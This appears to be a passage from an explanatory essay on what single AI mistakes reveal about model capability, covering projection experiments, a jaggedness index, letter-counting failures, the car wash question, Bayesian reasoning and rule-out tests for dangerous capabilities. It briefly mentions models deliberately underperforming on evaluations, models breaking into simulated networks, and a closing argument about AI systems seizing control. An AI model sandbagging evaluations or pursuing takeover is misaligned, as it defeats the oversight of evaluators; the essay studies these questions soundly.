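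For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change it, and trained a small language model to predict when that would happen. The model predicted, for instance, that a correct answer about a television sitcom would be unlikely to affect what people expected in basic arithmetic. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

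In one example, people are unlikely to change their expectations for a complex chemistry question if a model correctly answers a basic question about colour, but are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. This fits the ability model, although Vafa and colleagues caution that such readings of individual examples do not always hold.

It is therefore hard to say what most people would conclude from a model's failure to count apples. They may think that counting has little to do with computer security and not change their view of the model's security skills. Or they may consider counting so basic that a model which fails at it must be bad at everything. There is some support for the second reaction. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. But they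 may well believe this and still think one answer is too little to judge a model by.

### Mistakes that people miss

A simpler reason why easy mistakes weigh more is that people notice them. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) asked people to check labels on 30 sentences, each describing either a laptop or a jacket that somebody wanted to buy. There were three groups of 45 people, and everyone saw eight wrong labels, so the labels were always 73% accurate. The first group saw mistakes on easy sentences, which everyone in an earlier test had classified correctly. The second saw them on difficult sentences, and the third on practically impossible ones, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

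Participants did not know which sentences the researchers counted as easy. Even so, they estimated the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% when on difficult ones and 78% when on impossible ones.

These estimates largely followed the number of mistakes participants spotted. Participants accepted 64% of the labels as correct when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 79% when they were on difficult ones and 86% when they were on impossible ones. Some said they agreed with the label whenever they were unsure. This can be explained without any theory about the labeller's ability, and participants did not know whether a person or a machine had made the labels.

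The greater visibility of easy mistakes cannot explain the maths results in the same way, because Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether ChatGPT's answer was right. Outside the laboratory, the effects of visibility and projection probably add up. Anyone can see that a chatbot has miscounted apples, but only a specialist can see a gap in a proof, so the public will mostly see mistakes on easy tasks, which projection leads people to judge most harshly.

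### An experiment that found no extra penalty

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, although they had expected to. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to a more complicated layout of seven. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

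Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. The software drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This rule gave participants a reason to bid what the chance was worth to them.

Seeing more failures reduced the bids, from an average of $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference. The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones (p = 0.161), and the gap did not widen with more failures. Participants also rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the experiment. This measure of expected performance showed a small but significant difference between easy and hard failures, in the predicted direction (p = 0.036).

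The result on bids is good evidence against a large extra penalty in this setting, but not against a small one. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents. The data are still compatible with a true difference of 3 cents, which is about as much as two additional failures lowered bids for the tool.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care not only whether a tool matches their expectations but also how clearly they can see what it can and cannot do. Calculators are very unlike people, but we know what they are good for and use them without hesitation. Participants in this experiment saw ten results in order of difficulty, then a summary that included the percentage of failures, so they could learn directly that the tool failed on simple diagrams and managed complex ones. In the maths experiment, participants saw one result and had to guess the rest, so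 they had more reason to rely on a general idea of ability.

The method of measurement may matter too. Easy mistakes may change what people believe about AI without much changing what they will pay to use it, which would explain why the ratings differed and the bids did not. However, the difference in ratings was small and only just significant. The mistakes also may not have been strange enough, since failing to draw three connected boxes is odd but not nearly as absurd as recommending baby food to someone who wants a car seat.

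Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid less than those who saw five hard ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a proper test, but people who often hear about AI may have learned to expect strange failures.

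The amount of evidence participants had seems the most convincing of these explanations because it accounts for both results. If it is right, mistakes on easy tasks damage people's estimates most when people have little other evidence. They would therefore affect someone who knows a model only from one funny screenshot more than someone who uses it every day.

### Overrating AI after a hard success

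Projection can also make people overestimate AI. In the maths experiment, the difficulty of the question mattered more after a success than after a failure. People who see an AI solve a problem that defeats most people tend to assume it can do everything easier, as they would with a person.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared eight language models, all now superseded, by how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' results. GPT-4 came first when a user needed to be only 50% confident in a model before relying on it. When the user needed to be 99% confident, which made wrong answers count much more, GPT-4 came last by a small margin. It could answer more questions than the smaller models, but its correct answers also led people to expect too much of it on other questions. People who saw another model, Llama-2 70B, answer an economics question correctly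 became more confident that it would get a line of basic arithmetic right, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

The same reasoning can lead people to overestimate a danger. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did much worse at evasion than at network attacks. But a reader who learns that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network, which few people could do, may assume that they have all of an expert intruder's other skills, such as hiding from the defenders.

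In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, projection also makes people adopt AI too late as it improves, because its poor results on one kind of task keep their estimate of its overall ability low. Once that estimate passes their estimate of human ability, they start using AI for everything, including tasks that people still do better. None of these experiments asked about danger, but if people judge danger the same way, they could dismiss a dangerous capability for too long and then, after one impressive success, credit AI with abilities it does not have.

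## How uneven current models are

Human projection misleads people mainly when the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. GPT-3.5's results in school maths suggested that they do differ. In a field experiment with management consultants, cited in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI improved performance on some realistic tasks and reduced it on others that looked similar. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network but often invents facts, which suggests that newer models are uneven too. But people are also better at some things than at others, so one odd pair of results doesn't show how far a model departs from the human pattern.

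### An index of unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure this. The team, from Google DeepMind, calls an uneven profile "jagged". For each task, it compares the model's score with people's scores:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. If those scores follow a bell curve, a model with z = 1 does better than about 84% of people. Any z above 3 counts as 3 and any z below −3 counts as −3, so that one enormous score cannot swamp the others. (Researchers can choose a different limit.) The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's own z scores over N tasks:

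J = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ÷ N )

Here z̄ is the average of the model's z scores. A model has an index of 0 if it beats people by the same margin on every task or falls short by the same margin on every task.

Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two tests. Humans averaged 6.24 points on AIME 2025, a maths contest, with a standard deviation of 3.5. They averaged 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

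| Model | Maths score | z | Puzzle score | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z scores. Gemini 3 Pro has the lower index because it improved more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak, than in maths. The example only illustrates the method, because two tasks cannot represent everything a model does and Google has since replaced both models.

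The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues describe the maths baseline as expert. Measured against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score would probably reach the limit of 3, which would raise its index to about 2.0.

The index has a more serious limitation for judging danger, which is that it treats unusual strengths and weaknesses alike. A model that matches the human average on nine tasks and is far above it on the tenth has an index of 0.9. So does a model that matches it on nine and is far below it on the tenth, though the first could be much more dangerous. The limit of 3 can also hide differences, because a model far above people on everything would have an index of 0 however much its abilities varied. The full list of z scores is therefore more useful than the single number.

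### Profiles of newer models

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested models on many more questions, although most of the models were small or fairly old. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated eight abilities of six Google and OpenAI models. They took 19,535 questions from existing tests and had two AI models rate how much each question demanded of each ability. They then inferred the six models' abilities from which questions each got right. The aim was to learn how much difficulty a model can handle, which is more useful than knowing how many past questions it got right.

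All six models had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects. On the study's logarithmic scale, the average estimates ranged from 5.59 for factual knowledge to 0.29 for keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, was well ahead in planning, with 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best model, but it was still weak at keeping track of objects.

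These estimates may make the unevenness look greater than it is. The rating scales differ between abilities, so a level 4 demand on memory may not be as hard as a level 4 demand on object tracking. Raw accuracy varied less, with the models correctly answering 59% of the questions that needed factual knowledge and 46% of those that needed object tracking. Prunty and colleagues also did not give the questions to people, so their study cannot show how far the models' profile differs from a human one.

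A model can also answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave more than twenty models the same questions in several wordings, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?". They define a question's accessibility, A, as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly, and the model's accessibility profile as the spread of A across all the questions.

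The median model's answers to 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, were right with some wordings and wrong with others. The share was 37% in MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and 20–24% in two maths tests and a test of using software tools. It was only 6% in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, mainly because the models failed most of those questions however the researchers phrased them.

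Faghih and colleagues use the profile to calculate two chances for a user who tries k wordings:

chance that at least one succeeds = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

chance that all succeed = average of A^k

Two imaginary models show why the difference matters. The consistent model answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none. The inconsistent model answers every question correctly in half its wordings. Both average 50% accuracy. If a question is asked in five random wordings, the consistent model has a 50% chance of getting at least one right and the same chance of getting all five right. For the inconsistent model, those chances are 97% and 3%.

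The real differences were smaller but common. Among pairs of models with nearly equal averages, about half swapped ranks depending on whether a model had to succeed on only one of the five wordings or on all of them. Most of this was not due to randomness in the models' answers. On TruthfulQA, for example, two answers by Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

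For the median model, the standard wording gave the opposite result from most of the alternative wordings on 11% of MMLU questions and 15% of TruthfulQA questions. A screenshot of such a failure shows a real mistake, but most people who ask the same question in other words will get the right answer.

### Why models miscount letters

Perhaps the best-known mistake is the answer that "strawberry" contains two r's. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a language model does not process a word as a series of letters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. It learns from a large body of text which chunks are common enough to get their own token. The model then works with a numerical code for each token, which does not show how the token is spelled. A person who had only heard the word "strawberry" would have similar trouble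 counting its r's.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on eight downloadable models, all much smaller than the leading ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the right length for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but for only 46.2% of those that split into six or more. Words with more tokens are usually longer, which may explain part of the drop. A fairer test compares English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings split into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English, so they reveal more of the spelling. Across all the tasks, most comparisons showed no clear difference between the two, but random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 with a clear difference, so unfamiliar text was not the main problem.

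Tokenization probably doesn't fully explain why models miscount letters. *CharBench* (2025) found that models' accuracy at counting letters depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the word split into tokens. Some small models hardly seem to count. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and models from the Gemma and Qwen families gave the same answer, usually "1", to most questions.

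Larger models do better at giving a word's length. In tests by Larni and colleagues, accuracy rose from 70% to 88% to 96% across three sizes of the same model, after each had seen four worked examples. But when asked to copy out the text between two numbered positions in a long document, even the best model was right only 6.75% of the time. Most people would find that task tedious and make mistakes too, so failing at it is less absurd than miscounting the letters in a word.

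The leading models now usually count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, but they have struggled with small changes to the question. Opper's *How many r are in strawberry* records correct answers from four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that leading models of late 2025 answered the original question correctly but failed on variants, such as "strawberry" with an extra r, and presents evidence that developers had trained models on the original. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could finally count the r's in "strawberry". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…* (2026), a reporter then asked GPT-5.5 about "cranberry", and the model counted two r's instead of three.

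These trials were informal, with one or a few attempts each, and none used a GPT-6 model, so they do not give an error rate for the best current systems. But they suggest that a developer can remove a famous mistake without removing the weakness behind it. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a one-line program that counts letters exactly. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest measuring unevenness in whole systems, including their tools, as well as in models alone.

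### Training on answers that a program can check

Tokens help explain trouble with spelling, but not why a model might be better at contest maths than at working out what a user wants. Part of the reason may be a training method in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The method suits maths problems with one right answer and code that must pass a set of tests. It is harder to use for teaching a model to write a tactful email, because no simple program can check tact.

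Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more uneven by pushing them towards specific goals, though they did not test the idea. If they are right, some dangerous capabilities could improve faster than ordinary skills because success is easy to check. When a model tries to break into a computer, for example, it either obtains the password or does not.

Such explanations are still incomplete. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that researchers rarely know which intermediate results a large model needs for a task, or whether it computes them. It therefore studies small networks on an artificial task whose structure is fully known.

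### Scores that rise and fall together

Models that do poorly on one broad test, relative to other models, tend to do poorly on others too. The research group Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models in *Benchmark correlations* and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests put the models in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. The figure was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

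Other researchers have asked how much of the variation between models a single weighted combination of test scores can account for. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported that the best combination accounted for about half. Three analyses from 2026 found larger shares: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*. Zhu counted the same model at different effort settings separately.

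| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation along one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical share in tests of human intelligence. Zhu also found that models' average scores on the other tests accounted for 77% of the variation in their results on tests of professional work and multi-step tasks. A model that does much worse than its rivals on a broad exam will probably do worse at much else too. This is good evidence for treating failures as a sign of limited ability, provided the failure is a low score on a broad test.

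Scores on different tests correlate partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from many different years raises the correlations. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could be zero. Krakauer found that the first dimension explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, so the fall is weak evidence of growing specialization.

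Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities the scores reveal. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one analysis that found three with another that found one, and argues that such studies need a more varied set of tests. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that scores on abstract puzzles are a poor guide to which models users prefer or how well models do practical tasks. Their evidence is two charts with no reported correlations, so it is weaker than the evidence from the larger analyses.

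Models can be very uneven even when their scores on different tests are strongly correlated. Suppose three models score 20%, 30% and 40% at counting letters, and 50%, 70% and 90% at finding flaws in software. The scores on the two tasks rise in step, so the correlation is perfect, yet all three models are much better at finding flaws than at counting letters. Prunty and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their six models, which differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses. The correlations compare models with one another, while the jaggedness index compares a model with people.

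### Whether the unevenness will last

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the single dimension. In the "deep" case, one ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. A weakness could then persist for as long as no developer thought it worth fixing.

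Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent case in a second, much smaller dimension that it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to be good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced maths, which fits the company's known priorities. This dimension was only borderline significant.

Morris and colleagues expect models to remain uneven, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has argued the same. But Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that unevenness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced AI might learn whatever it was still relatively bad at. Larger models count letters better, and Gemini 3 Pro has a lower index. Both results fit that possibility, but they cover very few tasks.

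Gans offers a theoretical reason to expect unevenness to last as models improve. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge, where the pylons are things the model knows and the spans are the gaps between them. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average weighted by distance crossed is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Users therefore encounter weak spots more often than a simple average over the gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the long spans are still four times the length of the short ones.

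He places the pylons at random in his full model, and this assumption may be the weakest part of the argument. Developers look for failures and train models on them, as they seem to have done with "strawberry". That could close known gaps much faster than unnoticed ones.

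## What a single mistake is evidence of

Current models' abilities are uneven but related, so a single mistake is some evidence about a model's other abilities, though it is hard to work out how much.

### Bayes' rule and one wrong answer

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. For a model that may or may not be skilled at hacking, the rule is:

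odds after the mistake = odds before it × (chance that a skilled model makes it ÷ chance that an unskilled model makes it)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the mistake is no evidence either way. The closer it is to 0, the more strongly the mistake counts against the model.

Suppose somebody thinks the model is as likely to be skilled as not, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and then sees it fail a trivial question. The result depends on how often skilled and unskilled models fail such questions:

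| Assumption | Skilled models fail | Unskilled models fail | Likelihood ratio | Chance of skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models resemble people | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Models are uneven | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 44% |

These failure rates are invented to show that two people can apply the rule correctly to the same mistake and still reach very different conclusions if they disagree about the ratio. The strength of the evidence depends on that ratio, not on how stupid the mistake looks. Failing a fifth of all trivial questions is weak evidence about a model's hacking ability if models unskilled at hacking fail only slightly more often.

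The same mistake can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on who makes it. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of basic grammar mistakes. These may suggest a poor education when a native speaker makes them, but plenty of well-educated people make them in a second language.

More mistakes lower the estimate further, but only if they are independent. With a ratio of 0.8, ten independent mistakes would reduce even odds to a chance of about 10%, nearly as low as a single mistake with a ratio of 0.1 would. But ten screenshots of miscounted letters probably show mistakes with the same cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

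Other evidence matters too. Someone who is already 95% sure that a model is a skilled hacker, perhaps because of a good test result, starts with odds of 19 to 1. One trivial failure should then leave them 94% sure if the ratio is 0.8 and 66% sure if it is 0.1. Even on the assumption least favourable to the model, they should still think it is probably a skilled hacker.

### Which mistakes people see

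This calculation works for a question that somebody chose before knowing the answer, but people share screenshots on social media because the answers were absurd.

If AI models gave five billion answers a day and one in 100,000 were absurd, there would be 50,000 absurd answers a day that somebody could share. At a tenth of that error rate, there would still be 5,000, far more than anyone could look at. A person who sees one funny screenshot a day would probably see it at either rate, so the screenshot is almost no evidence of which rate is correct.

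Five billion is a round number for illustration, but the scale is realistic. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone in mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users. In July 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported OpenAI's figure of more than 1 billion active users.

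Google described this kind of selection in May 2024, after people had mocked the AI summaries in its search results. One summary had used a satirical article to answer how many rocks a person should eat. Google wrote in *AI Overviews* that "practically no one" had asked that question before the screenshots spread, that some people seemed to be making up nonsensical searches to provoke errors, and that many of the screenshots were fake. Google had an obvious interest in this explanation, though it pointed out that anyone could check the history of the rocks question in its public search statistics.

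Mistakes can be common even if people share only the striking ones. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 searches by the startup Oumi. The summaries were right 85% of the time with an older model and 91% with a newer one, which still means millions of wrong answers every hour at Google's scale. The questions came from a test of factual knowledge, so the rate for everyday searches may differ. But estimating any rate requires a count like this, and most of the wrong answers were probably too dull for anyone to share.

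### Which model and which prompt

A screenshot may also come from an older or cheaper model than the one people are worried about, or from a bad prompt. A question that spread early in 2026 shows how much these details matter. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but chatbots kept recommending walking. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* notes that AI sceptics took this as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all.

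In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once, and 42 chose walking. He then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 gave mixed answers. One model that was right at first was wrong in all ten repeats, and another that was wrong at first was right in six. When a model's answers vary like this, whether a single screenshot shows a right or wrong answer depends partly on luck.

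A model's brand did little to predict whether it would answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 was always right, while every other Claude model was always wrong. Newer models weren't reliably better either. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time. All of these developers have since released newer models.

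Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose to drive. More than a quarter made a mistake that supposedly no human would make. Some were probably clicking without much thought, but the result is still a reason not to guess how rarely people fail.

Changing the prompt made an even bigger difference. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several prompts on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each, with the car wash 100 metres away. The model never answered the bare question correctly. It answered correctly 6 times when the prompt included details about the user, such as that the car was in the driveway. It answered correctly 17 times when told to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, although this instruction added no facts about the car. In all 17 cases the model had described the task as getting the car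 to the car wash.

The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt, though. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts with that instruction alone. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Both studies tested only one question, but they show that a model can fail a question every time with one prompt and almost never with another.

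### Can and cannot

One success can be enough to show that a model can do something, but failures are evidence against a capability only if testers have seriously tried to get the model to succeed. Even then, a run of failures only puts an upper limit on how often the model would succeed.

A success shows a capability only if it didn't come from luck. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that picks every word at random. It will occasionally give the right answer to any question, but nobody would call it capable. They therefore regard a single hand-picked success as weak evidence and look for reliable success across many cases. Luck is a serious concern with a short sum, which a model might guess correctly, but much less so with a break-in, where many steps have to work in order. Harding and Sharadin also accept that for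 some harmful abilities, success in one situation may be enough to cause concern.

People who judge AI by its worst answers may be slow to notice dangerous abilities. Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks, so these people see little progress. By the time an uneven model's worst work is as good as a person's, its average and best work will be far better. Coey argues that waiting for the silly mistakes to stop is closer to careless than cautious, though it may feel cautious.

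### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists use the word competence for an underlying ability and performance for what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied it to machines' bizarre failures. Adults sometimes say "I swimmed" even though they know the past tense is "swam". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect things to fall. They may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

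*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes several things that can similarly hide a language model's competence. A test may demand an extra skill. For example, a model asked which of two numbered sentences is better English may choose the wrong number even though it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. A model may also have too little computation. One experimental model filled a gap in a sentence about glow sticks and jars incorrectly after a few internal steps but correctly after more. Finally, one process may interfere with another. In a small network that has learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic, memorized examples can still interfere with that method.

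Comparisons with people can be unfair for similar reasons. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which humans did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The humans had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, they did at least as well as the humans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against holding models to standards that humans would not meet either, and this warning applies to the car wash question too.

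A failure can still count against a model under this distinction, although its defenders can always say that it had the competence and that something else went wrong. Firestone also describes a case where a failure did count. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never learn to talk, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability. The equivalent for a model is to provide the tools, time and prompts that it might have lacked, and see whether it still fails.

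Harding and Sharadin offer a more exact standard, by which a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model counts as trying to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its answer, so they don't have to assume that it has intentions. Testers can check this by seeing whether the answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording. A model prompted to reply "57" to everything fails this check, because it answers 23 + 34 correctly but gives the same reply to 24 + 34.

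A model that refuses to write malicious software hasn't tried to write it, so the refusal is little evidence that it can't. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to avoid harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, not how well it does when it tries. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is equally poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Easy tests that rule out hard abilities

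Testing directly for a dangerous capability can be slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a rule-out test instead. If a model fails this easier test, they conclude that it lacks the capability. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Karnofsky proposed that evaluators first describe a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that they could run in principle. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators could then design tests that are easier to run, such as answering questions about the subject. Failing one of these should be strong evidence that the model would fail the limit eval.

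Under Karnofsky's condition, the designers must be able to argue that passing the easier test is a prerequisite for passing the harder one. If every model able to guide the amateur can also answer the questions, then a model that can't answer them can't guide the amateur. Capable models almost never fail the easier test, so the likelihood ratio for a failure in Bayes' rule is close to 0.

Suppose capable models fail the questions 1% of the time and incapable models fail them 60% of the time. Starting from even odds, a failure reduces the chance that the model is capable to less than 2%. A pass raises it only to 71%, because 40% of incapable models pass too. So the test can rule the capability out but cannot establish it. If a model can have the capability without being able to answer the questions, and capable models fail them 30% of the time, a failure still leaves a 33% chance that the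 model is capable, which is too high to rule the capability out.

The argument is strongest when every route to the harm requires the skill. A model that cannot produce working code in any form, for example, is unlikely to write a new attack program on its own. The argument fails when the model can work around the missing skill, for example by using a tool or leaving that step to a person. Counting letters is a poor test for ruling out hacking ability, because a model can write a program to count them and very little hacking depends on it. People can easily pick the wrong prerequisites if they assume that models must learn things in the same order as humans.

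A refusal can also look like a failed test. If developers have trained a model not to discuss weapons, it may score badly on questions it could otherwise answer. Testers need to remove the effect of that training, or at least count refusals separately, before they rely on the score.

Rule-out tests also stop being useful as models improve. Karnofsky wrote that most tests in 2024 were much easier than anything needed for a catastrophe, and that they could be reassuring only while models did badly on them. Bengio and colleagues reported that by 2025 several companies' tests could no longer provide that reassurance about biological weapons. A model that passes even the limit eval may still be unable to cause the harm outside a controlled test, but Karnofsky argued that developers should assume a strong possibility that it can, because they would have no practical way left to find out.

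Someone who decides that a model is harmless because it recommended walking to the car wash is treating one question as a test that can rule out every danger. That might work if the mistake came from lacking a skill that every dangerous task requires. Planning around unstated requirements could be such a skill, but one wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks it, especially when a different prompt produces the right answer.

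### When a mistake is strong evidence

A mistake is much more informative if it keeps happening when testers change the question. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on the car wash question and two similar situations, with six wordings of each. Six of the models preferred walking in every wording of the car wash question, and those six were right on only 9 of 108 prompts across all three situations. The study also varied the distance and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. Needing the car weakened that preference somewhat, but it should have decided the answer.

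An explanation for a mistake is much more informative than a screenshot of it, because the explanation can predict other mistakes. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) suggests that models advise walking to the car wash because of salience bias: the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car. A model with this weakness should also have trouble with other tasks where an obvious number competes with an unstated requirement.

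The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings but was right only once in ten attempts in Wunderlich's test. The two tests used different distances and ways of getting an answer. A mistake that recurs in one kind of test is good evidence about the model's reliability in similar conditions. It becomes good evidence about capability only if it also persists when the model is given better prompts, more time and suitable tools.

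A mistake can also show that an earlier success came from memory. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who correctly separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he has seen all of them before with their labels. If he fails with vases that are new to him, his perfect score was never evidence of skill. They also cite researchers who found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a set of questions about cause and effect. The models that could count the r's in "strawberry" but not in an altered version of the word may have memorized the answer too.

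If a model solves a published hacking exercise but fails an equally hard unpublished one, the failure cancels the evidence from the success, because the model may have memorized the published solution. Someone whose estimate of the model's skill rose from 50% to 90% after the success should lower it to around 50% or below. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the break-ins at AISI's Zero Energy network, because nobody had planted a route that the models could have read about.

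The new version of a test must be no harder than the old one in other ways, which is difficult to ensure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, and one team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another team replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code.

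A mistake also matters when it affects a step that the harm requires. If a criminal gang wants to steal customer records unnoticed, a model that repeatedly sets off alarms is failing at part of the crime. If the model had miscounted apples instead, we would have to guess how closely that ability is linked to the ones the crime requires. Setting off alarms would matter much less if the gang were attacking a company where nobody watches them. Similarly, an invented quantity in a model's laboratory advice could ruin a novice's work, because the novice may not know enough to notice it, while an expert might correct it in seconds.

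## When unreliability lowers the danger

If a harm takes many difficult steps, a model that often fails at such steps may be unable to cause it. In *AI's Reliability Gap*, Witkin (2026) applies this reasoning to the most extreme danger, AI systems seizing control from people. Witkin argues that a takeover would require thousands or even millions of "high-precision, high-stakes executions", and that models too unreliable for ordinary office work will not manage that. This is a much better argument than dismissing AI because of one funny screenshot, since it relies on systematic tests of work that somewhat resembles the feared harm.

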